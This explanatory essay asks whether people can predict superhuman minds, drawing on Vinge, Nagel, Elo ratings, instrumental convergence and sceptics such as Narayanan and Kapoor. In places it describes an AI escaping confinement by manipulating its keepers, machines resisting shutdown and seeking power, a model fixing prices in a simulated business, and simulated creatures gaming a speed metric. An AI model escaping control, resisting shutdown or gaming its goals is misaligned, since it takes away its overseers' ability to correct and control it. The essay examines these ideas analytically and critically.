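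However, people may not forecast as well as chaos allows. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, an AI model, beat a leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Chaos also doesn't prevent long-range forecasts of averages. We can predict that London will be warmer next July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular July day.

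A system that can act doesn't always need a long forecast. A cyclist can't predict every wobble of a bicycle over the next mile, but can correct each one as it comes. Chaos can also reduce the effort needed to steer, because a small push in the right place has large effects later. In the 1980s, NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 through the tail of a comet it wasn't designed to visit.

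## How can people reason about a mind more capable than their own?

Early in his career, Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him as saying that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied this difficulty to the real future. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

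Yet Vinge's essay predicts quite a lot about superhuman minds. He expects them to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also argues that nobody could safely lock one up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and within a few years the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

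In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments from 13 people on Vinge's idea, along with Vinge's reply, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson then wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. In the email debate that followed between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

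Even this milder claim combines three abilities that people can have separately: predicting a mind's actions, predicting their outcome, and imagining what it is like to be that mind. A chess fan watching a world champion usually cannot guess the next move and may have no idea how it feels to play so well, but can still make a good guess about who will win.

### What it is like to be a bat

Most bats find their way by sonar, making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argues that people cannot imagine how this feels to the bat. Someone can picture having webbed arms, poor eyesight and a habit of hanging upside down in an attic, but that only shows what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat. Thomas Ward's students invented alien animals by copying familiar ones and altering them. Nagel doesn't think people can imagine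 a bat's experience by altering their own in a similar way, whether they add to it, subtract from it or modify it.

But Nagel's argument is only about experience. He thinks people can form a "schematic" idea of a bat's mind from its structure and behaviour, including that it feels some version of hunger and fear. He also sees no comparable obstacle to studying a bat's nervous system. In his example, a Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event, though not how it looks to people.

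Biologists have learned a lot about bats without knowing how sonar feels. They can predict that a hunting bat will call faster as it closes in on an insect, because it needs more frequent information about a nearby moving target.

A superintelligence might similarly have experiences that nobody can imagine, or none at all, but people could still study what it does. They would lose one method of prediction, imagining themselves in its place. Nagel's problem matters much more for finding out whether a machine suffers than for predicting what it will do.

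### Predicting a win without the moves

Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he can predict the result of Garry Kasparov's game against an ordinary grandmaster even though he can't predict Kasparov's moves. He compares this to riding through an unfamiliar city with a friend who is driving him to the airport. He doesn't know which turns the friend will take, but he knows they will end up at the airport.

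Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict because anyone who always knew what it would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who want a superhuman chess program must give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, to show that someone can predict the result of a game without knowing which moves will lead to it. Suppose a spectator estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, this suggests that the spectator has overlooked the move's strength, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably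 a blunder.

Elo ratings make the prediction exact. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Rating advantage | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.316) | 0.76 |
| 400 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) | 0.91 |
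| 800 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) | 0.99 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a player with an expected score of 0.91 may win fewer than 91% of games. Over 100 games, it could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The best program of 2020, rated 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, would have an expected score of 0.98 against him. That figure is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

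The formula contains nothing about chess, so it can't predict individual moves. Other models can partly predict them. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes one that gives a probability for every possible move, using the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. According to *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, those numbers correspond to Elo ratings, and the model itself has no information about the pieces or the board. But it depends on programs that evaluate moves better than the player does, which wouldn't exist for a mind stronger than every available program.

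#### When the goal and the record are missing

Predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing his goal. If he were trying to let a child win, his skill would make him more likely to lose. The prediction also requires a record of many games played under the same rules against similar opponents. The amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. A rating based on the program's usual games would have predicted that he would lose almost every time, but by Elo's formula, his results would put him about 460 points ahead of it.

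People may not know an unfamiliar AI's goals and may have no record of its behavior in relevant situations. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, but not necessarily what the system learned to aim for. They may also have thousands of test results, none of which show how it would behave if it ran a power grid or believed nobody was checking its work.

A mind's behaviour can give clues to its goal. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a thermostat's owner can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter infers that something is controlling the temperature because it stays the same while the heating varies. An investigator could also put obstacles in a machine's way and see whether it still reached the same result by another route. Another commenter mentions a pinball, which also ends up in a predictable place, but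 a pinball doesn't go around an obstacle that blocks its path downhill.

Such tests can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation tried so far. A driver heading for the hotel beside the airport would take the same route as Yudkowsky's friend until the last turn.

### A map of possible minds

Bats and thermostats suggest that there are many kinds of mind, or at least of goal-directed system. In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the "space of possible minds" by charting the many separate differences between systems. He objected both to drawing a single line between things with and without minds and to arranging everything on one smooth scale.

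Traits that go together in humans may not go together in other minds. In people, wide knowledge usually goes with a lasting memory, and each person has one body and one life story. An LLM knows more facts than any person, may keep nothing from a conversation, and can run as thousands of identical copies. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and a typical human has just one of them. To know whether a superintelligence would be ambitious, someone has to treat ambition as a separate feature and find out what might produce it.

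In his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan charted minds by two dimensions, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. The chart allows for beings that are highly conscious but nothing like people. It is less useful for predicting what a machine can do, because it doesn't measure intelligence. A superhuman chess program could be near the bottom of both dimensions.

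A map like this shows which minds are conceivable, not which are likely or even possible. Some of the 1,024 combinations may be contradictory. AI companies explore only a small part of the map, because they train systems on human writing and sell them to people. People also choose the map's dimensions, and may leave out any they have never encountered.

### From goals to likely means

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012, holding that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, but that many different goals would require the same means. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal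 is to make paper clips both need electricity, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off.

This argument, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't require the machine to fear death or enjoy power. It can also work in reverse. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could work out that it carried electricity efficiently, and guess that an intelligent designer had built it for some unknown purpose.

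A small example shows why so many goals might give a machine a reason to stay on. Suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off or stay on and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to serve its goal best, there is a nine in ten chance that the machine has a reason to stay on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind, often called power-seeking theorems.

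The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had suggested, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. He didn't find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he did find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

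The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an AI would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Most people would find more money useful, but very few rob banks. He also argues that the leading power-seeking theorems don't prove the claims people have used them to support. In the example of the ten outcomes, the nine-in-ten figure comes entirely from the assumption that all goals are equally likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the figure wouldn't apply to a machine they had successfully trained to accept being switched off.

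Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that developers don't fully control what a system learns, and that a machine far more capable than a bank robber would face fewer deterrents. Both points are reasonable, but they are additional claims about training and ability that need their own evidence.

The argument is most convincing when someone knows the system's goal and what it can do. For example, an economist could have predicted from the instruction to maximise profit that Claude Opus 4.6 might fix prices in its simulated business. Vinge's prisoner is a harder case. The reader assumes the prisoner wants to get out, because people do. A confined machine would have a reason to escape only if escaping served one of its goals.

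### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters can also extend the trend in a machine's measured abilities without assuming anything about its goals. In chess, a forecaster using ratings up to 2006 would have predicted a rating of about 3,500 for the best program of 2020. The actual rating was 3,558, so the prediction would have been close even though the programs were already beyond the human level.

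Chess is an unusually favourable example because it has fixed rules and a rating scale that extends beyond the human level. Many AI benchmarks stop at 100%, so they can't measure any further improvement. Extrapolating a trend also requires enough measurements. Nobody could have predicted Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 from the best general-purpose model's 0.5% six months earlier.

Even a correct forecast leaves most of Vinge's questions unanswered. No one could tell from the chess trend that AlphaZero would give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, or that professional chess would survive once no human could beat the best programs. Vinge based his own date largely on trends in computer hardware, which measure the computing power available to a machine rather than its abilities.

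### Insects, companies and natural selection

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate, thought by analogy with insects that people might predict simple things about a superintelligence without following its thoughts. He was responding to the common argument that trying to understand a superintelligence would be hopeless because it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. Finney called this comparison unfair because insects don't understand anything. He thought it fairer to ask whether their instincts work as well on humans as on the rest of their world. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and cockroaches and fleas live off humans very successfully.

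However, his examples are all animals that coped. Passenger pigeons gathered in enormous flocks, which protected them from hawks but made them easy for people to kill in great numbers, and the last one died in 1914.

Damien Sullivan argued in the same debate that companies and markets are already superhuman systems. No one fully understands a Boeing 747, but a company can build one. Its chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on more analysis than one person could do. People can often use a company's goals to predict what it will do, such as cut costs when profits fall. But companies consist of people, who need sleep, disagree with one another and sometimes report their employers' crimes to the police.

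Vinge thought evolution offered the best analogy for machines surpassing people. Natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected machines to make a similar leap beyond people. Evolution also shows how a process with no mind can meet a standard in unexpected ways. When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed in the 1990s, some grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk.

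*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) offers a less dramatic comparison. People used tools to make more precise tools, and eventually had lathes and milling machines far more precise than any human hand. Physical limits still kept that precision finite.

| Comparison | What it suggests about superintelligence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Insects and people | Simple rules can work on a much more capable mind | Insects can't study people or influence how they develop |
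| Companies and markets | People can live with systems that no individual understands | They consist of people and depend on human cooperation |
| Natural selection | A process can find solutions that nobody expected | It cannot plan ahead |
| Machine tools | Improvement can pass the human level and still have limits | Tools have no goals, and precision is much easier to define than intelligence |

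Using several comparisons makes it easier to notice what each one leaves out. If companies and natural selection both exploit a badly chosen standard, that is better evidence than two stories about dishonest employees, because the processes are so different. Still, none of these comparisons includes a single planner that thinks much faster than people, so they could all be misleading in the same way.

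### Can anyone test these claims?

If a mind is by definition beyond human understanding, almost anything it does will fit the description. Suppose an AI behaves helpfully for ten years. Someone who believes it is secretly planning a takeover can say it is waiting, and someone who believes it is benevolent can say they expected this. Neither has learned anything from the ten years unless they said beforehand what would change their mind.

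Participants in the 1998 debate noticed the problem. Hanson complained that many of them expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it, so no single view received enough criticism. Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. *Machine Learning Futures 6* makes the related complaint that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines different aspects of intelligence into worst-case scenarios without defining intelligence.

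Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a broader sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt a technology and adapt to it. They also think power matters more than intelligence and that people can limit the power they give to machines. In their view, policies aimed at a speculative superintelligence can do harm now. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defences if one of those companies failed.

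The charge of untestability is fair against the bare claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but less fair against claims about specific abilities. Anyone can check a predicted chess rating, or a prediction that a machine will resist being switched off in an experiment. Vinge said what he would expect to see if the singularity were not coming, including computer hardware that stopped improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate its design. His second most likely scenario in 1998 was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

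Researchers can also study gaps in ability that already exist between AI models. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to label examples for training the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, and with an improved training method it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. Such experiments let researchers measure how well a weaker model can train a stronger one, though they don't show that people could supervise a superintelligence in the same way.

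Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They don't expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI becomes much better at either, that would count against their view that human abilities in these areas are already close to the limit.

Experiments can also test whether talk of superintelligence distracts people from existing systems. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, some of whom read about AI as a threat to human existence. Reading this made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, so they don't show whether governments and research funders, with limited time and money,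 neglect one problem when they take up another.
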